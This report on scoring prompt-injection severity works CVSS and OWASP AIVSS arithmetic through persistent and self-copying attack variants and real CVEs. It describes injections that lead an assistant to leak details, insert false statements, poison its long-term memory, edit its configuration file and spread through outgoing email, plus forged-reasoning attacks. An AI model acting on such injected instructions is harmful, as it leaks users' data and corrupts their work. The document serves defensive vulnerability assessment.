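# How severe is a prompt injection that persists or spreads? Scores, bounty rules and the case for escalation

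## Persistent and self-propagating injections, and what a severity rating measures

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, such as a chat assistant or an agent that can read email and run code. The injection is text that the model treats as an instruction although the person or system it serves did not intend it as one. The term dates from 2022. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in material the assistant will read, such as an email, a document or a web page, and needs no access to the assistant. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The model treats that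 line as a command, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

Many injections act only during the session (one continuous conversation or task) in which they arrive. A persistent injection is stored somewhere the assistant will read again, so it can act in later sessions. A self-propagating injection makes the assistant copy it into material that other assistants will read. Security teams already use scores, lists and payment rules to sort software flaws, but it is not obvious how these should account for persistence or self-propagation.

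### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. He thinks a complete fix may never come, and advises designers to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

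Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts every token into a vector, and it uses the same conversion for the developer's instructions and for a stranger's document. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of these vectors and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate anyone can reach is

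P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The error therefore reaches zero only with no overlap, and ordinary words such as "write" and "help" turn up in instructions and documents alike. That settles the matter for raw token vectors. For the deeper internal states, where the model has mixed in context, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it, which makes this the softer part of the argument.

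They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. This conclusion does not cover how often attacks succeed, or designs that take the decision away from the model, such as a separate policy engine that decides whether to allow a memory write. A vendor that cannot rule out an injection may therefore still be able to stop it from persisting.

Developers wrap text in role labels that mark it as coming from the user, from a tool, or from the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, which role it was assigning to each token. In one test conversation, text in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability even inside labels that marked it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak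 data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Crude injections succeeded in only 0–2% of these tests on every model but one, and adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

So labels and delimiters help, but they are not a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) correctly states.

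### Where an injection can last

An injection can delay its effect without any long-term memory. *Google Gemini*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, describes a test from late 2023. Gemini would not open the user's private files in the same turn that it read untrusted material, so Rehberger sent an email with a hidden instruction that applied to the user's next request. On that next turn, Gemini fetched a document from the user's drive. The instruction remained only in that chat, so a new chat would have started without it.

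Long-term memory removes that limit. Many assistants save facts and preferences in a store that outlives the session. Memory poisoning means getting attacker-chosen content saved in that store, or in any other from which the assistant retrieves. *MemoryDojo* (2026) formalizes the process, with M(t) as the state of the memory after session *t*. When the user sends a prompt in the next session, the system searches M(t) and adds what it finds to the model's context. If the assistant reads a hostile page in session 3, the page becomes part of that session's record and the system may write some of it into M(3). Any later search can then bring it back without further action by the attacker. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve stored entries without verifying where they came from, so nothing flags the entry as foreign.

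*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two points where a memory-poisoning attack can still fail. The system often summarises or rewrites material before saving it, which may remove the hostile part, and a saved entry has no effect if the search doesn't rank it highly enough to return it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the steps separately. Its attack planted a false memory about the user in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6. Once the system had retrieved a false memory, the assistant took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model.

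That second range leaves out every session in which retrieval failed, so it overstates the danger of any one session. But the risk grows over repeated sessions. Suppose an assistant retrieves the planted entry in one out of ten later sessions and acts on it in 60% of those sessions. The chance of harm in a given session is then 6%. Over twenty sessions, if they are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is 71%.

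Injections can also persist in retrieval stores, which are indexed collections of documents, often a company's own, that an assistant searches to answer questions. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) divides such attacks into injection, storage, trigger and execution, and reports 1,700 test cases on five models. Nearly half the attacks succeeded on the two weakest models, while ChatGPT blocked about 85%. The models are now old and the tests mixed in other techniques, such as fake tools, so the figures are weak evidence about persistence alone. Unlike a personal memory, a retrieval store may serve many people. If a whole department searches the same store, one poisoned document can reach everyone there without copying itself.

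Configuration files matter mostly for coding assistants, many of which read a file of standing instructions whenever they start work on a project. If an injection gets the assistant to edit that file, the assistant will load the edited version every time, so the injection doesn't need to rank highly in a search to be read.

### How an injection can spread

An injection can spread only if an assistant can write to something another assistant will read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists emails, calendar events, web pages and desktop notifications as places where attackers plant instructions, and assistants also write to several of these. Email is the clearest example, because an assistant that drafts replies puts its output straight into other people's inboxes. An injection in a shared document spreads more slowly, because a colleague must first ask an assistant about the file.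 When someone copies a code repository, an injection in it can be copied too, and the next reader may be a coding assistant with permission to run commands.

At each hop, the instruction must survive copying, and the next assistant must read it and act on it. A person who checks outgoing mail can stop the chain. If nothing stops it, security professionals call the vulnerability wormable, meaning that an attack can spread from victim to victim without further action by the attacker.

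### Five judgements about a vulnerability

When someone reports a flaw of this kind, several different verdicts may follow, and people often quote one as though it were another.

| Judgement | Question | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is this vulnerability if exploited, given how hard it is to exploit? | Usually the vendor; sometimes a third party |
| Risk | How likely is harm in this particular setting, and how large? | The organisation that uses the software |
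| Repair priority | How soon should someone fix it? | The organisation that uses the software, or an agency advising it |
| Bounty eligibility | Will the vendor accept this report and pay for it? | The vendor |
| Category rank | How does this whole class of flaw compare with other classes? | The body that publishes the list |

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams. Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on fixed properties of the vulnerability, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. Scores up to 3.9 are low, up to 6.9 medium, up to 8.9 high, and higher scores critical. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has analysts assume a reasonable worst case across all the environments where the software runs. It leaves the number of customers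 affected, financial losses and reputational damage out of CVSS entirely. Organisations can adjust the score to their own circumstances, but the published score is normally the base score.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that the base score measures severity, not risk, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) repeats this warning on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page. If a firm uses an assistant that reads only public brochures, and a hospital uses the same product to read patient files, both have the same vulnerability with the same base score, but the hospital's risk is much greater.

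The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a decision tree for prioritising repairs, with four outcomes (Track, Track*, Attend and Act) that range from routine patching to fixing as soon as possible. Technical impact, which the guide from CISA (2022) likens to CVSS severity, is only one of the inputs. Another is whether an attacker can automate the attack, and CISA suggests thinking about this by looking for barriers that stop the vulnerability from being wormable. This input alone can change the outcome. Take a flaw that attackers already exploit, that gives them partial control, and that has a medium effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being. The outcome is Track if they cannot automate the attack and Attend if they can, even though the technical impact is the same.

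A vendor's bounty scope sets out which reports it accepts and pays for. A vendor may decline to pay for a type of report because it already knows of the problem or cannot fix it, so a refusal does not show that the flaw is harmless. Category ranks are even less specific to individual flaws. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its list for language-model applications. That category includes everything from a prank to the theft of a mailbox, so its rank does not show how severe any one injection is.

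A CVE record is the descriptive data attached to a vulnerability's CVE identifier, as defined by the CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. It is not one of the five, although people sometimes take its existence as proof that a flaw is serious. Many of the organisations that issue identifiers and records, called CVE Numbering Authorities, are vendors. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to name a product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and cite a public reference, but it need not include a severity score. Issuers may not assign or refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI.

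Under another rule, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, which gives a vendor some room to argue that evading an injection filter isn't one. A further rule reserves separate identifiers for flaws that can be fixed independently. If a vendor could block unsafe memory writes without fixing the underlying injection, there is a case for treating the memory write as a separate vulnerability.

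The vendor's own severity score now matters more. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add its own score to every record. Since April 2026, it has no longer routinely scored records that already have a score from the issuer, because submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026).

### One attack in three variants

An employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a document from outside the company. The document contains an indirect prompt injection.

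In the one-session version, the attack ends when the session ends. The assistant discloses one minor detail to the attacker, such as the title of the employee's next meeting, and adds one false statement to the summary.

In the stored variant, the assistant does the same, and the instruction also enters its long-term memory. Whenever a later session retrieves the entry and the assistant acts on it, the assistant leaks another minor detail and adds another false statement to the employee's work. This can continue until someone finds and deletes the entry.

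The self-copying variant extends the one-session attack without using long-term memory. The instruction also enters the employee's outgoing emails. Other users' assistants read those emails, and each one that acts on the instruction leaks a detail about its own user, inserts a false statement, and passes the instruction on.

The attacker writes one document in every variant, and the harm on each occasion is equally small. The variants differ only in the number of occasions and victims. Which of the five judgements should differ between them?

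## How CVSS scores persistence and spread

Severity is usually calculated with a formula, so anyone can work out whether it differs between the three variants. FIRST released CVSS 3.1 in June 2019 and CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. The older version still matters because the published flaws discussed below all have 3.1 scores.

### The metrics and formula in version 3.1

Under FIRST's 3.1 specification, an analyst chooses a value for each of eight base metrics. Every value except those for Scope has a fixed weight.

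| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low and High rise to 0.68 and 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
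| User Interaction (UI) | Whether anyone besides the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether harm reaches a component under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
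| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A security authority is an application, operating system, sandbox or other component that controls access to a set of resources. The analyst's eight choices form a vector, a string of abbreviations such as AV:N for a network attack.

The first four weights give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

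The last three give an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If Scope is Unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Score = Impact + Exploitability

If Scope is Changed:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

In both cases the score has a ceiling of 10 and rounds up to the next tenth. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

FIRST's CVSS group set these constants by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then adjusting the formula until it reproduced the bands to within half a point. A combination of metric values that the group considered High can therefore score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, so a difference of a few tenths near the edge of a band means little.

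None of the eight metrics measures how long an attack lasts or whether it copies itself. Duration comes up only in the definition of High availability impact, where a total outage gets the same High rating whether it ends when the attacker stops or continues afterwards.

CVSS has no metric for the number of victims. The closest is Attack Vector, which reflects the number of potential attackers. FIRST gives its Network value the largest weight because more people can attack over a network than in person.

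The 3.1 specification does mention worms in its optional temporal metrics, which adjust a base score as exploits and patches come out. Exploit Code Maturity is High, with a weight of 1, if a worm is already delivering the exploit. The weight is 0.91 if nobody has an exploit. A worm therefore can't raise a flaw's score above its base score. For example, a flaw with a base score of 6.1 would score 5.6 before anyone had exploit code and 6.1 with a worm in circulation.

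### The three variants in version 3.1

In the one-session variant, the attacker sends the document from outside (AV:N), faces no special obstacle (AC:L) and needs no account (PR:N). The employee has to ask for a summary (UI:R). The harm stays within the assistant (S:U) and consists of one minor disclosure (C:L) and one false statement (I:L), with no disruption (A:N).

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

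ISS = 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.3916

Impact = 6.42 × 0.3916 = 2.514

Score = 2.835 + 2.514 = 5.349, which rounds up to 5.4

That is a Medium. The stored variant has the same vector and also scores 5.4, even if it goes on leaking details for months.

An analyst who thinks this understates the problem can raise integrity to High. ISS becomes 1 − (0.78 × 0.44) = 0.6568, impact becomes 4.217, and the total of 7.052 rounds up to 7.1, which moves the attack's severity rating from Medium to High.

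CVSS rates Integrity impact as High if the attacker can alter everything, or can alter only some files but "malicious modification would present a direct, serious consequence". It rates the impact as Low if the changes cause no direct, serious harm and the attacker either can't control their consequence or can make only limited changes.

The argument for High is that the attacker has altered data the assistant consults repeatedly. An instruction in memory can steer many later answers, which gives the attacker more control than one false sentence does. The definition of availability also allows small harms to add up. An attack that uses up a little of a server's working memory each time counts as High if repeating it eventually brings the service down. But FIRST gives no matching example for integrity or confidentiality, and the server example ends in a complete outage. Twenty trivial errors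 in an employee's summaries may never add up to comparable harm.

FIRST also tells analysts to count only a final outcome that they are confident the attacker can reach. In one example from its *User Guide* (2019), a web server discloses its administrator password to a remote attacker. The analyst counts only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody has shown that the attacker can reach a login prompt. In another, the attacker already has a local account and can log in with the stolen password, so the analyst counts a High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. By the same reasoning, a researcher who shows only that an assistant saved a hostile memory has proved less than one who shows a later session acting on it.

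Low fits the stored variant described here better, because each false statement is minor. High would fit an injection that controlled something serious, such as where the assistant sends payments, whether it was stored or lasted only one session. Persistence alone justifies High only when repetition turns small harms into a serious one.

Base scores assume a reasonable worst case, and an attacker who can plant a mild instruction can often plant a harmful one, so this assumption raises the scores of all three variants together. A vendor can't lower the stored variant's score by arguing that many users switch memory off. FIRST has analysts assume whatever configuration the attack needs, unless it is an unreasonable one, such as a system with its security features disabled.

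The self-copying variant raises a different metric. If the analyst marks Scope as Changed and leaves the impacts at Low:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.3916 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.3916 − 0.02)^15 = 2.727

Score = 1.08 × (2.835 + 2.727) = 6.007, which rounds up to 6.1

The closest precedent among FIRST's examples is cross-site scripting, in which a flaw in a website lets an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Scope is Changed because the website's flaw causes harm in the browsers. Similarly, when the first employee's assistant follows the injection, it causes harm in other people's assistants.

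The comparison is imperfect because a visitor's browser doesn't share the website's flaw, while the next assistant has the same flaw as the first and the injection exploits it again. An analyst could reasonably treat every hop as a new attack that scores 5.4. Scope also depends on who receives the email. If both employees use one company-wide assistant under one set of access rules, a literal reading leaves Scope Unchanged. The case for Changed is stronger when the email reaches another organisation, but FIRST excludes negligible effects on the other component, and the title of a meeting is close to negligible.

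Even if the analyst marks Scope as Changed, the impact metrics reflect only the worst-affected component, not the total across components. The score is therefore 6.1 whether the injection infects one colleague or ten thousand.

| Variant | Analyst's choice | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-session | Values as above | 5.4 | Medium |
| Stored | Integrity stays Low | 5.4 | Medium |
| Stored | Integrity raised to High | 7.1 | High |
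| Self-copying | Scope stays Unchanged | 5.4 | Medium |
| Self-copying | Scope marked Changed | 6.1 | Medium |

Splitting the attack into two vulnerabilities, an injection and an unsafe memory write, would not by itself raise these scores. When one flaw leads to another, FIRST lets analysts score the chain by combining the easiest exploitability with the worst impact, without summing the impacts.

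Choices unrelated to spread can change the score by more than the 0.7 points for a change of Scope. Attack Vector, for example, is Network if the flawed program itself receives the malicious data, and Local if another program passes the data to it. A hosted assistant that opens an email attachment falls under Network. If the employee saves the document and an assistant on the laptop reads it from disk, an analyst could choose Local, which would lower the one-session variant's score from 5.4 to 4.4.

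Attack Complexity can lower the score of a persistent injection. An analyst might regard storage and retrieval as conditions outside the attacker's control and choose High complexity. With integrity still at Low, the stored variant then scores 4.2, less than the one-session variant, although it can do everything the one-session variant does and more. That lower score is hard to defend because the immediate leak and false statement don't require storage or retrieval. The analyst should score this easier part of the attack at 5.4 and treat the stored part as an additional outcome.

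### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS 4.0 has eleven base metrics. FIRST narrowed Attack Complexity to cover only the defences an attacker has to get around, and added Attack Requirements for other conditions, such as a race condition the attacker has to win. The chance that a search won't return a poisoned entry fits Attack Requirements better, since ranking search results is not a security measure. User Interaction now separates passive involvement, such as viewing a page, from active steps like dismissing a warning.

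The most important change for self-copying injections is the removal of the Scope metric. Analysts now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent system. FIRST defines a subsequent system as one, other than the vulnerable system, "whose security policy is violated as a result of the exploited vulnerability".

This lets analysts record harm to other people's assistants separately in the vector, but they still have to decide where one system ends. FIRST counts software as one system if it has a coherent function and set of security policies. Typically, that is a product that serves a purpose for its customer. A hosted assistant with a million users could be one system under that definition, or thousands if each customer company sets its own policies.

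If the analyst decides that the other assistants are subsequent systems and rates the harm to their confidentiality and integrity as Low, the score does not change. This is because of how version 4.0 calculates scores.

CVSS now bases its scores on expert comparisons instead of a single weighted formula. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups called MacroVectors, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked the groups with the Elo method used for chess players. Five members of FIRST's CVSS group marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. A table assigns a score to the worst vector in each group, and milder vectors in the group score slightly less.

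CVSS sorts harm to subsequent systems into three levels. The top level is for threats to human safety, which only the customer's own analysts can enter. The middle level requires at least one High impact. Every other combination falls into the bottom level, so "no impact" shares a level with "Low confidentiality and integrity impact". The algorithm makes small adjustments within a level based on the distance to the next level down. The bottom level has no level below it, so the algorithm skips this adjustment. FIRST wanted every change of metric to move the score by at least 0.1 where possible, but it isn't possible here, and going from no impact to Low confidentiality and integrity impact leaves the score unchanged.

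The self-copying and one-session variants therefore have different vectors but the same score in version 4.0. Spread would raise the score only if it seriously harmed another system. The stored variant is scored much as before, because it moves into a more severe group if its integrity impact is High but not if it is Low.

FIRST also introduced six supplemental metrics, which are optional for vendors and never change the score. Two of them look relevant to persistence and spread.

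The Automatable metric records the answer to the question "Can an attacker automate exploitation events for this vulnerability ..." The answer is Yes if attackers can reliably automate four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. FIRST gives a wormable vulnerability as an example of a Yes, but a flaw doesn't have to be wormable to get one. An attacker could use a short script to email the one-session document to a million addresses, and if the injection worked reliably, that variant would also get a Yes. FIRST's sample reasons for a No include attacks that need human direction for each target and default protections that make exploitation unreliable, neither of which concerns whether the attack copies itself.

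Recovery describes how well a system restores its services after an attack, which FIRST judges by "performance and availability". Its values are Automatic, User (someone has to intervene) and Irrecoverable. A poisoned assistant keeps answering at normal speed, so there is no interrupted service to recover, even though the stored variant seems to fit User because the entry stays until someone deletes it. FIRST similarly says that an attacker who alters a website's pages harms its integrity but not its availability, because the server still works. A vendor could stretch the definition of Recovery to cover a poisoned memory, and customers might find that useful.

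A third supplemental metric, Value Density, distinguishes attacks that take over a single email client from those that take over a central email server. One person's poisoned memory resembles the client, while a poisoned retrieval store that serves a whole department is closer to the server.

Organisations that want persistence to affect the score can add a new group of metrics under FIRST's extension rules, provided they leave the existing metrics and formulas unchanged. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, for example, adds factors for memory and multiple agents on top of a CVSS score.

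### What drove the scores of published flaws

Published scores for real flaws are a check on this reading of the rules. The CVSS 3.1 formula reproduces the published score of each flaw below, with one discrepancy in a secondary listing.

The clearest case of memory poisoning is CVE-2026-41713 in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding language models to Java programs. Spring's developers warned in *CVE-2026-41713* (2026), an advisory of 8 May, that a malicious user could store text in an application's conversation memory and affect how the model behaved in later turns. They rated the flaw High and released fixed versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-41713* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives it a score of 8.2. The vector describes a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction, with Unchanged scope, Low confidentiality impact, High integrity impact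 and no availability impact.

This matches the stored variant with integrity raised to High, except for User Interaction. Spring's attacker is the user who types the text, so nobody else has to do anything, which raises the score from 7.1 to 8.2. If the analyst had chosen Low integrity, the flaw would have scored 6.5, which is Medium.

Spring AI therefore shows that an analyst can rate the integrity impact of a poisoned memory as High, but not that persistence was the reason. The advisory doesn't explain the rating, and it mentions later turns of a conversation, not later sessions. Spring AI is also a library, and FIRST has analysts score a library for the worst case among the programs that someone might reasonably build with it. A program that let the model change important records could justify a High integrity rating even without memory.

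EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) scored higher even though it didn't persist or spread. The flaw let an outsider extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a public vulnerability database, records that Microsoft gave it 9.3 and NVD gave it 7.5. Both chose High confidentiality impact with no privileges and no user interaction. Microsoft rated integrity impact Low and Scope Changed, while NVD rated integrity impact None and Scope Unchanged.

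Adding the Low integrity impact to NVD's 7.5 raises the score to 8.2, and changing Scope as well raises it to 9.3. Microsoft may have reasoned that Copilot exposed data belonging to other services, each with its own access rules, while NVD may have treated Copilot and the data as one system. FIRST's definition allows either reading. The 1.8-point gap between 7.5 and 9.3 is larger than the 1.7-point gap between the lowest and highest scores in the table of the three variants.

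A flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, is a test case for how CVSS scores spread. An attacker could use a prompt injection to run commands on a developer's computer. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025), an entry in a security company's database that credits Johann Rehberger among others, warns that the flaw might in some cases lead to wormable command execution. The flaw's score is 7.8, for a Local attack of low complexity that needs no privileges but requires the developer to take part.

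All three impacts are High because an attacker who can run commands can read, change or disrupt almost anything on the machine. Scope is Unchanged, so the score doesn't count harm to other victims. A Changed scope would have raised the score to 8.6. The Local attack vector lowered the score more than the Unchanged scope did, since the same flaw with a Network vector would have scored 8.8.

STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives a score of 8.0 for CVE-2025-64660, a later flaw in the same family of products. Microsoft's summary doesn't mention self-copying. The two vectors differ only in that the later flaw can be exploited over a network, which raises its score, and requires low privileges, which lowers it. The earlier flaw, which carried the worm warning, therefore scored slightly lower for reasons unrelated to worms.

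| Flaw | Persistence or spread | Scored by | 3.1 score | What pushed the score up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, CVE-2026-41713 | Stored text affects later turns | VMware, which issued the CVE | 8.2 | High integrity impact, no user interaction |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | None | Microsoft | 9.3 | High confidentiality impact, Scope Changed |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | None | NVD | 7.5 | High confidentiality impact |
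| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Possibly wormable | Microsoft | 7.8 | All three impacts High |
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-64660 | None | Microsoft | 8.0 | All three impacts High, network access |

CISA adds a Yes or No answer to many CVE records on whether an attack can be automated. CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)*, a reference page from the US coordination centre that helped develop CISA's decision tree, explains that this answer and the CVSS 4.0 metric of the same name should be interchangeable. If Automatable tracked whether an attack copies itself, CISA should have marked the GitHub Copilot flaw Yes and EchoLeak No.

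CISA marked EchoLeak as automatable. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) shows that it marked the GitHub Copilot flaw as not automatable. These ratings make sense if CISA was judging how easily an attacker could hit many targets directly, because EchoLeak needed no action from the victim, whereas the GitHub Copilot flaw needed a developer to do something on a local machine. Someone searching CISA's data for worms by filtering on Automatable would have found EchoLeak and missed the GitHub Copilot flaw, which was the one they were looking for.

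### Why hosted assistants often have no CVE

A CVE identifier helps customers find out that they are running something they need to fix. Spring AI's users, for example, had to upgrade to version 1.0.7 or 1.1.6. But Microsoft 365 Copilot customers had nothing to install once Microsoft had changed the servers it runs on. The EchoLeak record has a dash in place of a version number and a tag for products that exist only as a hosted service.

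That tag shows that the CVE Program accepts records for hosted services. But the vendor usually issues identifiers for its own products, and it can fix a hosted assistant without publishing anything. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. EchoLeak fits that policy, and so does CVE-2025-53787, another Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, which STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists as Critical on Microsoft's own scale.

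In that second case, STAR Labs gives a base score of 7.5, which is High, so Microsoft's Critical label does not come from the CVSS band. The listing is inconsistent. Its vector has no integrity impact, but the breakdown beside it shows a Low one, which would raise the base score to 8.2 and be consistent with the temporal score of 7.1 on the same page. Both base scores are below the 9.0 that CVSS requires for Critical.

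Published scores cover libraries, software that customers install, and hosted flaws that a vendor thought serious enough to announce. If a vendor rates a memory-poisoning report as low and fixes it on its own servers, it may never publish a CVSS vector. The high scores above therefore don't show how vendors rate the average memory-poisoning report.

### How consistently people apply CVSS

Evaluators disagreed about CVSS scores before anyone applied them to assistants. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated certain metrics inconsistently, even for common types of vulnerability. When 59 of the participants later scored the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful.

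These were conventional software flaws with established scoring habits, but memory poisoning has few precedents, and its score depends on the disputed choices (integrity for the stored variant and Scope for the self-copying one). There is little reason to expect better agreement here, and two experienced organisations have already put EchoLeak in different severity bands. Such disagreements will also become harder to see because NVD now leaves many records with only the vendor's score.

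*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs* (Bahar and Wazan, 2024) scored 56 attacks from published research under CVSS and several other schemes. Scores varied little from one attack to the next. Bahar and Wazan attribute this to metrics with a small set of fixed values, such as those in CVSS. The finding fits the worked example, in which three attacks with very different reach can all score 5.4.

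Their method weakens the result, however. Each score is an average of ratings from three language models, and averaging tends to smooth out differences. These 2024 models may also have missed distinctions a trained analyst would draw. The arithmetic above is firmer evidence for the narrow point about persistence, because it doesn't depend on who does the rating.

Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS still works for many AI security findings. Her example is a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal another customer's order, which is a loss of confidentiality like any other. She would rate harmful or misleading output outside CVSS, on a scale designed with each client, a service that Intigriti sells.

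Her division could split the example attack. The leaked meeting title is plainly a confidentiality loss. The false statement in the summary could count as an integrity loss, because an attacker caused it, or as a misleading response that belongs on the customer's own scale. An analyst who took the second view would set integrity to None, which would lower the one-session variant's score from 5.4 to 4.3.

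## How OWASP's AIVSS adds memory and multi-agent factors

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to score risks that CVSS leaves out. The analyst first scores a flaw under CVSS 4.0, then adds points for features of the AI agent that contains it, such as long-term memory or contact with other agents. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but much worse in an autonomous agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

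The project released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It was still current in July, when Westcott reviewed it for the security company Spektion (Westcott, 2026, *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*).

### The factors and the formula

The analyst gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
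| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Some write access, tightly limited | Broad, high-authority tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions, not for actions | Natural-language prompts drive planning and tool use |
| Context | No signals from its surroundings | Narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
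| Non-Determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session only | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited changes, such as one role per tool | Takes on new roles as it runs |
| Multi-Agent | Works alone | Limited coordination with one or two known agents | Complex orchestration or swarms |
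| Self-Modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The sum of the ten values goes into two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The base is the CVSS 4.0 score. The agent's features can add some of the remaining 10 − base points, and how much they add depends on the factor sum. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is true. The default is 0.97 because OWASP reasons that a prompt injection is plain language that anyone can reuse, so a demonstration is nearly as dangerous as an attack.

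The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. The default is 1. AIVSS rounds the final score to the nearest tenth and uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

All ten factors carry equal weight, so long-term memory adds as much to a memory-poisoning score as natural-language control does. OWASP publishes a matrix of which factors matter most for each type of risk, and it lists Persistence, Context and Opacity for memory manipulation. But the matrix is only guidance and isn't part of the formula.

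### How much memory adds

OWASP works through ten cases, all at the default settings. In the memory case, a disgruntled employee with high privileges poisons the retrieval store behind a company's public-relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The CVSS base score is 5.8 (Medium), and the factors sum to 7.5, including 1 for Persistence.

Uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.0555

Score = 5.8 + 3.0555 = 8.8555, which rounds to 8.9

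Setting Persistence to 0 and leaving the other factors unchanged lowers the factor sum to 6.5, the uplift to 2.648 and the score to 8.4, which is still High. Memory therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 3.1 points of uplift in this case, which is meant to be about memory.

It matters more in the goal-manipulation case, where an attacker gradually shifts the aims of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. Here the base score is 2.1 and the factors sum to 6.5.

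Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.981

Score = 2.1 + 4.981 = 7.081, which rounds to 7.1

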